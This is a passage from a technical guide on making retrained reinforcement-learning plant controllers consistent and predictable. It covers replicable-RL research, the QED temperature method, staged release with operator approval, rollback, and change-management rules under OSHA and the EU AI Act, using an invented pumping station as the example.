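Some theorists have looked for algorithms that produce exactly the same policy when run twice. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a definition that Impagliazzo and colleagues had proposed the year before for learning from fixed samples. A training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $\rho$-replicable if

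$$\Pr_{S_1, S_2, r}\big[\mathcal{A}(S_1; r) \neq \mathcal{A}(S_2; r)\big] \le \rho$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent datasets from the same plant, and $r$ is the algorithm's internal randomness, which is the same in both runs. If $\rho$ is 0.05, at least 95% of such pairs of runs give identical policies.

Sharing $r$ amounts to reusing the seed, which is not enough for an ordinary algorithm once the data changes. Replicable algorithms also remove most of the small differences between the two runs' estimates by rounding:

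1. The algorithm estimates a quantity, such as the value of starting A, from its data.
2. It uses $r$ to place a grid of evenly spaced values at a random position.
3. It replaces the estimate with the nearest value on the grid.

Suppose two runs estimate a value as 10.03 and 10.06, and the grid spacing is 0.5. The estimates round to different values only if a midpoint between two grid values falls between 10.03 and 10.06, which has a probability of 0.03/0.5, or 6%. Otherwise both runs continue with the same number. Rounding introduces an error of up to 0.25. The grid's position has to be random because a fixed grid might have a midpoint exactly at the true value. The two runs would then round in different directions about half the time, however much data they had.

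Eaton and colleagues illustrate the problem on a small grid with two goals. The agent moves up, down, left or right, but 30% of the time it slips to one side of the direction it chose. A standard algorithm produced one policy that usually reached the left goal and another that usually reached the right one. The researchers then ran their replicable version 150 times with different amounts of data. It soon produced only a few value estimates, and with more data most of the differences between them disappeared. This version needed far less data than the theory required, in some cases by several orders of magnitude.

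In theory, replicable algorithms need a very large amount of data. When the algorithm has to explore for itself, the bound in this 2023 work grows with the seventh power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the data by 128. *From Generative to Episodic* (Hopkins, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to the square for tasks with few steps, so doubling the states multiplies the data by four. It also proved that no replicable algorithm can do much better than the square. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only twice the data when the states double. Halving $\rho$ multiplies the data by four under all these replicable bounds.

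Operators only need two controllers to behave alike, which may take much less data than making them identical. Karbasi, Yang and colleagues studied a setting where the algorithm can sample any action in any state, as it could with a suitable simulator (*Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Their efficient algorithm for identical policies needs data proportional to the cube of the number of state–action pairs. If the two policies only have to be close, the data needed is proportional to the number of pairs, and the runs don't have to share random numbers.

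To share $r$, the company has to store it, since a different $r$ may give a different policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a replicable algorithm can still produce an enormous number of policies across different seeds. They instead require every run to return a policy from one short list, whatever its seed. Their algorithm treats all actions within a certain tolerance of the best as equally good and takes the first in a fixed order. If A comes first and the tolerance is 0.1, the controller starts A even when B looks better by 0.03. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this also handles ties that nobody has noticed.

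A fixed tolerance would create new near-ties. With a tolerance of 0.1, if B were better than A by exactly 0.1, one run might estimate the gap at 0.09 and choose A, while another might estimate it at 0.11 and choose B. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw the tolerance at random, which makes it unlikely to fall so close to a gap.

The guaranteed length of Zhang and colleagues' list grows with $|S|^2|A|H^2$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. With 50 tank states, 4 actions and 96 steps, this expression comes to about 92 million, before an unstated constant factor. The list is short only compared with the $4^{4800}$ possible policies, so the guarantee gives operators very little assurance. Zhang and colleagues report that their action-selection rule also made practical algorithms more stable, and engineers could use it without relying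 on the guarantee.

### Replicability with many or continuous states

The algorithms in these papers treat each state separately, which is impossible when a tank level can take any value. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each pair of state and action by $d$ numerical features and calculates the pair's value as a weighted sum of them. The algorithm rounds the weights, and two runs with the same rounded weights give every pair the same value.

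When this algorithm has to explore, its bound on the number of simulated episodes grows with $d^{56}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so doubling $d$ multiplies the bound by about 70 million billion. The researchers acknowledge that some of their worst-case guarantees may seem impractical. In an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart, a related algorithm produced identical weights in many of its 100 runs while using a fraction of a standard set of records.

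They also tried rounding on neural networks that play two Atari games, MsPacman and Breakout. They rounded the networks' value estimates rather than their weights and compared the actions that 15 runs chose in the same recorded states. Rounding made the runs agree more often. In Breakout, however, the returns were low, so the controllers often agreed on bad actions. When the researchers combined rounding with regularization, which discourages extreme weights, the runs still agreed more often and the returns were about as high as without either change. Regularization alone did not produce high agreement.

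The formal guarantees don't cover retraining after the plant has changed, because the definition assumes that both datasets come from the same plant. Rounding may still help if the change is small. If fouling shifts one value by 0.05 and the grid spacing is 0.5, the rounded value changes only 10% of the time. But a controller depends on many values, so some of the rounded values will almost certainly change.

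### How QED works

Hussing and colleagues aim for similar policies rather than identical ones. Their method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), works with ordinary neural networks. It penalizes every run for departing from the same uniform policy, which gives all actions equal probability. The penalty requires no deployed controller and no information from other runs.

With a uniform anchor, the exponential formula for the best policy becomes

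$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b e^{Q(b)/\alpha}$$

The penalty weight $\alpha$ is usually called the *temperature*. At a low temperature the policy nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a small error in the estimates can change its choice. At a high temperature it acts more randomly, and the same error changes its action probabilities only slightly. Hussing and colleagues therefore raise the temperature in states where the runs disagree about the values.

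Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be two runs' value estimates in one state, and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between them for any action. For a chosen number $\kappa$, both runs use the temperature

$$\alpha = \max\left(\alpha_{\min},\; \frac{\Delta}{\kappa}\right)$$

The theorem says that the KL divergence between their policies is then at most $2\kappa$. To prove it, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies:

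$$\ln\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)} = \frac{Q_1(a) - Q_2(a)}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}$$

The KL divergence is the average of this expression over actions drawn from the first policy. The first term is at most $\Delta/\alpha$. Each part of the sum $Z_2$ is at most $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$ times the matching part of $Z_1$, so the second term is also at most $\Delta/\alpha$. The total is at most $2\Delta/\alpha$, which is at most $2\kappa$ because $\alpha$ is at least $\Delta/\kappa$.

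A second theorem shows that, in an idealized version of training where both runs use this shared temperature, their disagreement shrinks with every round of updates and the temperature falls with it. The estimates end up close to the optimal values, and the remaining error depends on the minimum temperature $\alpha_{\min}$.

In practice, a run can't see the estimates of another run. Many algorithms already train two critics on the same data, and QED uses the disagreement between them instead:

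1. In a given state, the program draws eight actions from the current policy.
2. Both critics estimate the value of each action, and the program takes the size of each difference.
3. It summarizes the eight differences by an expectile, a weighted average in which differences above the result count nine times as much as those below it.
4. It divides the result by $k$ times the number of separate outputs that the controller sets. This is the temperature, which the program keeps between a minimum and a maximum.
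5. It trains the policy with that temperature.

The setting $k$ corresponds to $\kappa$, so a smaller $k$ pushes the runs closer together. The method uses an expectile instead of the theorem's largest difference because searching for the maximum would favour actions the policy has rarely tried, where the critics are least reliable.

To check whether two critics can stand in for two runs, Hussing and colleagues compared the disagreement between critics early in training with the disagreement between runs. Tasks where the critics disagreed more also tended to have more disagreement between runs ($R^2 = 0.77$), but this doesn't show that the critics disagree in the particular states where runs do. The two critics also learn from the same data and can share its biases. If a run tries A on quiet nights and B on busy mornings, both critics may overrate A. They would then agree with each other,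 and QED would not raise the temperature.

### Similar probabilities and predictable actions

A low KL divergence does not guarantee that operators can predict the action. Suppose that one run values A and B at 10.1 and 10.0, while another values them at 10.0 and 10.1. The largest difference is 0.1. At three temperatures, the policies are:

| Temperature | Run 1's chance of A | Run 2's chance of A | KL divergence | Theorem's limit | Chance that run 1 makes the same choice twice |
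|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 4.9 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 2 | 61% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.005 | 0.2 | 50% |

The divergence at temperature 1 is about a thousandth of what it is at 0.02, but only because both controllers choose almost at random. At 0.02, an operator who had learned how the first controller behaves could at least predict its actions. If the engineers make the controllers always take the most likely action, run 1 starts A and run 2 starts B at every temperature in the table, so raising the temperature has not made the runs agree.

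Exact ties are worse. If the pumps are identical and a run estimates their values perfectly, the formula gives each pump a probability of 50% at any temperature. All runs would then agree on the probabilities, but each controller would choose a pump at random. In the theory, QED's ideal result at the invented station is therefore a controller that operators could never learn to predict.

A tie-breaking cost solves this. If the cost makes B's value 0.4 lower than A's, a run with accurate estimates starts A 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. QED then helps prevent errors in the estimates from producing a firm preference for B in some runs. Engineers could also replace the uniform anchor with a simple written rule that starts A first. Hussing and colleagues cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues that reduced variation between runs by keeping policies close to a conventional controller.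 A plant about to install its first learned controller often has a conventional one that could serve this purpose.

There is good evidence that QED does more than add randomness in tasks with continuous actions. In the 100-step comparison by Hussing and colleagues, described earlier, QED considerably reduced the total distance between actions, and they conclude that the policies' average actions had also moved closer together. In the running task, three ordinary runs began in three different ways, but all the QED runs they compared began with the same wide jump. These results don't settle the case of two pumps, where there is no action halfway between A and B.

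### Results and what they leave open for plants

On the 18 simulated tasks described earlier, Hussing and colleagues added QED to two base algorithms that cope fairly well with high temperatures. SAC-LN is a standard algorithm with extra normalization in its networks, and MAD-SAC also trains its critics on data from a learned model of the task. They found:

| | SAC-LN | MAD-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between runs | About a hundredfold lower | About a hundredfold lower |
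| Return with a well-chosen $k$ | No loss | No loss |
| Return at the tightest settings | More than 10% lower | About 5% lower |
| Variance of returns between runs | No similar reduction | Up to 50% lower |

With SAC-LN, the loss came mostly from individual runs that failed to learn. A fixed high temperature also brought the policies closer together, but at the lowest divergence its average return was about 7% lower than QED's. QED tends to take longer to learn, because the policy keeps exploring until the critics agree. The researchers suggest starting with the largest $k$ that clearly reduces the divergence, and lowering it only if consistency matters more than training time.

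They also report that the critics can take a long time to agree. In tasks with many separate outputs, the divergence often stayed above their threshold of 1. Agreement may be easier to reach for a supervisory controller that moves two or three setpoints than for a simulated body with many joints.

The experiments used simulated bodies and mechanisms, such as walkers, a fish and a pole on a cart, but no industrial plant. All the tasks had continuous actions, whereas the theorem assumes a limited number of separate actions. The experiments are therefore closer to controlling valves than on/off pumps, although the theorem strictly covers only the pumps. Each comparison used runs on an unchanged task, so the results do not show whether QED keeps a controller's behaviour similar when engineers retrain it for a fouled pipe or a new feed. The researchers also measured divergence in the states that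 the policies normally visited, which may include few rare events such as a burst main.

Engineers with a plant simulator could test much of this by running the seed-baseline comparison between the old and updated simulators with and without QED. Repeating the comparison with a tie-breaking penalty in the reward would also be worthwhile, since the penalty alone might bring the runs close enough together.

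## Testing, releasing and explaining the update

A candidate that passes the earlier comparisons has not yet run on live data, and the operators have never seen it. Engineers can release it in steps, giving it a little more control each time, and keep a tested way to take that control back.

### From replay to full authority

| Step | Who controls the plant | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
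|---|---|---|---|
| Offline comparison | Deployed controller | Changed actions and new errors, including in simulated rare events | Anything wrong in the simulator or the log |
| Shadow running | Deployed controller | Late, missing or badly scaled live data | The effects of the candidate's actions |
| Recommendations | Operators | Actions that puzzle operators, and how the plant responds to approved ones | The results of actions that operators refuse |
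| Limited authority | Candidate, within bounds | How the plant and other control layers respond over time | Behaviour outside the bounds |
| Full authority | Candidate | Behaviour in whatever situations arise | Seasons and rare events still to come |

At the invented pumping station, a new housing estate has raised morning demand, so the engineers have retrained version 6 of the controller to make version 7. They anchored version 7 to version 6, and pump A still starts first. The two versions differ mainly at night. Version 6 leaves both pumps off until the tank is down to 40%. If the tank is 68% full at 11 p.m. and loses four percentage points an hour, it reaches 40% at 6 a.m., just as the morning demand begins. Version 7 starts pump A at about 2 a.m. and fills the tank to 70% by 6 a.m.

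In shadow running, version 7 receives live measurements and computes its actions, but the software doesn't send them to the pumps. Engineers can then find faults that don't show up in a cleaned-up log, such as a reading that arrives late or in the wrong unit. As in a replay, they can't see what version 7's actions would do. For example, at 2 a.m. version 7 computes a command to start A, but version 6 keeps A off and the level goes on falling. Version 7 repeats the command every 15 minutes until 6 a.m., so the log contains 16 disagreements about one decision. If version 7 keeps a memory of past actions, the engineers have to feed it the actions the pumps actually took. Otherwise it will calculate as if A had been running since 2 a.m.

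An event that happens on one day in 30 has only about a 50% chance of occurring during three weeks of shadow running, so the simulator remains the main test for rare situations.

In the next step, the display shows what version 7 would do, and an operator approves or refuses. Engineers learn from the refusals which actions look wrong to people who know the plant. At ENEOS, engineers did a similar check before operators saw any recommendations. Control Global reports that the engineers trained the model further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

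The approval period also teaches operators the new behaviour. With each approval, they see a situation, the controller's response and the plant's reaction. An operator who has approved "start A" at 2 a.m. for a fortnight, and found the tank 70% full each morning, is unlikely to be puzzled when version 7 does so without approval. Operators will learn less if they approve out of habit. To discourage this, engineers could ask for approval only when a pump has to start or stop, and have operators predict the action before the display shows it.

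Operator approval doesn't show what follows an odd action, because if operators refuse the action, the plant never reaches the state it leads to. Giving the candidate limited authority lets engineers see what happens when its own actions determine the next state. They can limit how far it moves a valve or, for pumps that are either on or off, the conditions in which it controls them. The station's engineers let version 7 run the pumps while the tank is between 35% and 90% full, and a simple fixed-level rule takes over outside that range.

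Other systems also start receiving different inputs at this point. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper on European law, gives a hypothetical hospital example. A routine update recalibrates a program that scores surgical risk, and an unchanged ward alarm that uses those scores becomes less reliable. A retrained supervisory controller could likewise send setpoints that a lower control loop has never had to follow.

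*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. One reason is that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### Returning to the old version

Engineers should test switching back to the old controller before they need to, and at an awkward moment, such as when both pumps are running. They must keep the old weights with the matching software and input scaling. Operators must be able to switch back at any hour without calling an engineer.

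Going back is safe only if the old version can still handle the plant, and at the station it can't. After 6 a.m., with both pumps running, the tank used to lose about 6 percentage points before it recovered. With the estate connected, it loses 14. These are the lowest levels on a normal morning, against a permitted minimum of 30%:

| | Level at 6 a.m. | Lowest level before the estate | Lowest level now |
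|---|---|---|---|
| Version 6 | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Version 7 | 70% | 64% | 56% |

Version 6 would behave in ways operators recognize, but the tank would drop below its minimum by morning. A larger valve or a recalibrated sensor can make an old version unsafe in the same way, so engineers should run the old version in the updated simulator before each release. If the old version fails, they should remove it from the operators' options.

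The plant then needs a fallback that doesn't depend on training. CISA advises owners to provide mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for using them. The station's fixed-level rule starts A at 60% full and B at 50%. It wastes some electricity but keeps the tank above its minimum.

### When the old response should change

Version 7 deliberately departs from version 6 in how it fills the tank at night. Where the old response has become unsafe, the controller should change, and engineers should leave those states out of any penalty for departing from the old policy. A partial change may be worse than a full one. If the penalty limited the 6 a.m. level to 47%, a normal morning would take the tank down to 33%, leaving little reserve for a bad morning, and operators would still have to learn a new response.

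Changing a wasteful response needs more thought, because operators have to relearn how the controller behaves. If relearning one response costs £1,000, a change that saves £5 a week takes nearly four years to recover that cost, while one that saves £200 a week takes five weeks.

Operators may also have developed habits to work around the old fault. Someone who didn't trust version 6 overnight may have been starting A by hand before going on a break. If they keep doing this under version 7, they could interfere with a controller that already does the right thing. Operators therefore need to hear which interventions they can drop as well as which they should add.

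### A change notice for the pumping station

Guidelines for human–AI interaction recommend telling users when a model changes. Mohanty and colleagues point out that developers often can't test a model in every setting where people use it, so updates arrive silently or with little explanation. Plant engineers are better placed to test and explain an update because they know the one plant the controller will run, and their disturbance tests already show when the controller's response has changed.

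A useful notice gives those situations, the old and new responses side by side, the reason for each change and the signs that should prompt a takeover. A line such as "improved performance" gives operators nothing to act on. This would do for the station:

> **Pump controller: version 7 replaces version 6 at 10 a.m. on Monday 4 May**
>
> Pump A still starts first, and pump B still joins only under heavy demand. Three responses have changed.

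| Situation | Version 6 | Version 7 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Pumps off until the tank is down to 40% | A starts at about 2 a.m. and fills the tank to 70% by 6 a.m. | Since the new estate opened, the tank has fallen below 30% on three mornings |
| Daytime, ordinary demand | A starts at 40% | A starts at 44%, about an hour sooner | More in reserve for the afternoon |
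| Sudden rise in demand | B joins after about 45 minutes | B joins after about 15 minutes | The estate makes these rises larger |

> **Take over** between 6 and 10 a.m. if the tank drops below 50% with both pumps running. At other times, take over as before if both pumps have run for an hour and the level is still falling. In either case, suspect a burst main.
>
> **You no longer need to** start A by hand at night.
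>
> **To take over,** press FIXED LEVELS. Do not ask for version 6 to be reloaded, because it cannot keep up with the new morning demand.
>
> **Before your first shift with version 7,** complete the simulator session. Write any questions, and anything that surprises you, in the shift log.

The morning takeover sign is new because the old one would now lead operators to suspect a burst main every day. Before the estate opened, the level stopped falling within an hour of both pumps starting. It now keeps falling for about 80 minutes on a normal day.

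### Practice, shifts and version labels

Simulator practice should use the new controller with the updated plant model and concentrate on the changed situations. An instructor can pause the simulation, ask trainees what the controller will do next and then let it run. About half the situations should be unchanged, because trainees who see a change in every exercise learn to expect one everywhere, and people can be poor at telling whether a model has changed at all. The session should also include a burst main, so that operators don't first see version 7 handle one during a real emergency.

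Crews will gain experience at different rates. The night crew sees A start at 2 a.m. on every shift, while the day crew may see only the earlier start at 44%. An operator returning from two weeks' leave may not know about either. Engineers should therefore record each operator's hours with the new version, rather than assume that everyone is used to it after a month.

Crews may also explain the same behaviour differently, as the users in the photo study did. At handover, the outgoing crew can pass on which version is running, what it did that surprised them and when they took over from the controller. An engineer should answer the questions in the log where every crew can read the answers.

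The control display should show the version number, the date it took charge and its current authority, for example "Version 7, since 4 May, full control". Operators will then know which behaviour to expect after a return to the fixed levels. For the first few weeks, the software could also run version 6 in the background and show a marker when its choice differs, such as "version 6 would have left A off". The marker is most reliable at the first disagreement, because after that the plant is in a state that version 6 would not have produced.

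CISA recommends logging an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Adding the version number to each log entry would let an investigator check which version of the controller chose each action.

### US rules on managing change

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, covers processes with listed chemicals above set quantities, or with 10,000 pounds or more of certain flammable gases or liquids. It therefore applies to many refinery and chemical units, but usually not to water pumping stations.

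Under paragraph (l), employers must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before any such change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the changes needed to operating procedures, the time it will take and who must authorize it. They must also inform and train the affected employees before start-up of the process or the affected part. For a controller swapped while the plant is running, the sensible reading is that training comes before the candidate acts. Arguably, training should also come before the recommendation stage, not just during the approval period, because operators act on what they approve.

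The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Whether a retrained network qualifies depends on what the specification contains. If it lists only inputs, outputs, limits and a minimum return, a candidate that starts B first would satisfy it. The rule dates from 1992 and doesn't mention learned controllers.

Other texts support treating retraining as a change. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. *System and Best Practices to Manage the MOC Digital Transition* (Alabduljabbar, 2021) gives the industry definition of replacement in kind, which is stricter than the rule's because a replacement that differs from the original must not harm the function or safety of the item or of associated items. For safety systems,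 the ANSI/ISA-84 standard, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, explains replacement in kind as "like for like".

A network with new weights is hardly a replacement in kind if operators have to learn how it behaves, though copying the same weights to a new computer of the same specification would be. On this reading, even a small retraining needs the management-of-change procedure. OSHA (1996) explained in a letter that insignificant modifications are subject to the procedure unless they are replacements in kind, but that a small modification doesn't need a separate safety review before start-up if the plant's process safety information stays the same.

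Frequent updates could create a lot of paperwork. *Managing Change* (2021), a white paper from Operational Sustainability, which sells change-management software, puts the number of managed changes at a typical refinery or petrochemical plant at 200 to 2,000 a year. Twenty learned controllers, each updated every five weeks, would add about 200 a year. OSHA's guidelines allow a simpler process for changes whose impact is minor and well understood. An authorized person reviews a checklist, and someone tells the people affected.

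Skipping the procedure is riskier. Alabduljabbar, who works in loss prevention at Saudi Aramco, says the main way the procedure fails is that nobody starts it, and warns of "creeping changes" that accumulate uncontrolled. A series of small retrainings could accumulate in this way, which is another reason to compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the latest one.

A trial of a candidate is a temporary change, and temporary changes need control too. In 1974, an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people after a temporary bypass pipe failed. OSHA's guidelines recommend a monitored time limit for temporary changes, because they otherwise tend to become permanent. Each stage of a release should therefore have an end date, after which the plant returns to its previous arrangement or its fallback unless someone approves the next stage.

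### The EU AI Act and official guidance

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists one group of these, which includes critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. For water, gas, heating and electricity, the entry concerns safety components, so a controller that only schedules pumps, with separate alarms and interlocks, may fall outside it. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow.

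Those duties don't apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain EU safety laws. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act will cover systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs a high-risk controller in 2027 and retrains it in 2028 will have to decide whether the new weights count as a significant change in design.

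For systems that the Act does cover, the main question is whether an update is a "substantial modification". According to CERRE, this is a change that the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the plant's own company makes the modification, it takes on the legal duties of the system's provider.

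Under Article 43(4) of the Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording fits a controller that learns on the plant better than one that engineers retrain offline and then install.

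Offline retraining may still not require reassessment, because the general definition excludes changes that were planned for in the first assessment. CERRE treats routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind as a borderline case, but considers an update unlikely to be substantial if it follows a change plan declared in advance. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

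The high-risk requirements include human oversight, so a change in behaviour could matter even when accuracy stays the same. A provider could argue that starting B first doesn't affect the assessment, but a regulator could reply that operators who misread the controller can't oversee it properly. A provider can reduce this uncertainty by putting behavioural limits in the original plan, such as "A starts first" and a maximum shift in start times. Version 7's night filling would break a tight limit on start times, so its provider would need to have planned for it or consider a new assessment.

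CISA's guidance is voluntary and doesn't define when a retrained model counts as a change. It advises owners to validate models in simulated environments before deployment, and to set operating bounds that detect model changes affecting safety or performance. A company that followed this advice would test every retrained network, even one with the same architecture and inputs as the old one. CISA also suggests passing an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process, but this suggestion doesn't cover new versions of the system itself.

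### A completed acceptance record

OSHA's guidelines list what a typical change form contains, including the purpose, technical basis, safety considerations, training, duration and approvals. The station isn't under the US rule, but its engineers could use the same outline and add the measures of behaviour. Their completed record for version 7 might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Version 7 replaces version 6; same network structure, new weights |
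| Purpose | Keep the tank above 30% on mornings with the new estate connected |
| Technical basis | Simulator updated with eight weeks of demand from the estate; training penalized departures from version 6 except at night |
| Difference from version 6 | Actions differ in 9% of logged decisions; runs that differ only in seed differ in 3% |
| Disturbance tests | 200 run; version 6 acceptable in 171, version 7 in 192 |
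| Compatibility | Version 7 also acceptable in 170 of the 171 (0.99); same response in 126 (0.74) |
| New error | Tank reaches 29% if B fails during the evening peak; accepted because the low-level alarm gives time to act, and included in simulator practice |
| Deliberate break | Night filling; version 6 is now unsafe on normal mornings |
| Shadow running | 21 days; two faults in the demand signal found and repaired |
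| Recommendations | 28 days; operators approved 231 of 240 pump changes; seven of the nine refusals were night starts in the first week |
| Limited authority | 14 days, with the tank between 35% and 90%; no limit broken |
| Return | Switched to fixed levels four times, once with both pumps running; version 6 withdrawn |
| Procedures | Morning takeover sign revised; change notice issued |
| Training | All 12 operators completed the session; one repeated it after predicting 6 of 10 responses |
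| Approval | Operations, maintenance and safety |
| Review | After one month and three months; full authority ends after three months unless renewed |

The new error should have its own entry, because it occurs in the only tested situation where operators could rely on the controller before the update and no longer can.

### Signs that experience no longer fits

After release, engineers should monitor how operators use the controller as well as the plant's performance. A rise in overrides is the easiest warning sign to count. At the station, operators overrode version 6 about four times a month. If overrides occur independently and the rate has not changed, there would be six or more in about 21% of months and nine or more in about 2%. Six overrides in the first month would therefore be little evidence of a change, but nine would be worth investigating.

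The circumstances of the overrides matter as much as their number. If seven of the nine overrides came at 2 a.m., operators probably haven't accepted the night filling. If they all came from one crew, that crew may have missed the training or formed its own theory of how the controller behaves. A low count isn't always reassuring, because operators who wrongly expect the new version to handle a problem may fail to step in when they should.

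Late takeovers are harder to detect. The change notice helps because it gives a definite sign for each takeover. Engineers can measure the time from that sign to the operator's action, and count how often operators step in only after an alarm. Real cases will be few, so engineers can repeat the simulator session after a month and compare the times with those from before the release.

Operators who have lost confidence may also leave the controller switched off. The share of hours it runs, broken down by crew and time of day, will show this sooner than the average return, which can look good if the software calculates it only while the controller is running. CISA recommends regular review sessions that include operators, and these are a good time to ask why a crew prefers the fixed levels.

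Engineers can replay each override in the simulator from the moment the operator stepped in, leaving the controller in charge. If the tank stays within its limits, the takeover was probably unnecessary, and the notice or the training needs improving. If the tank goes outside its limits, the operator was right to step in, and the engineers should add the case to the disturbance tests for version 8.
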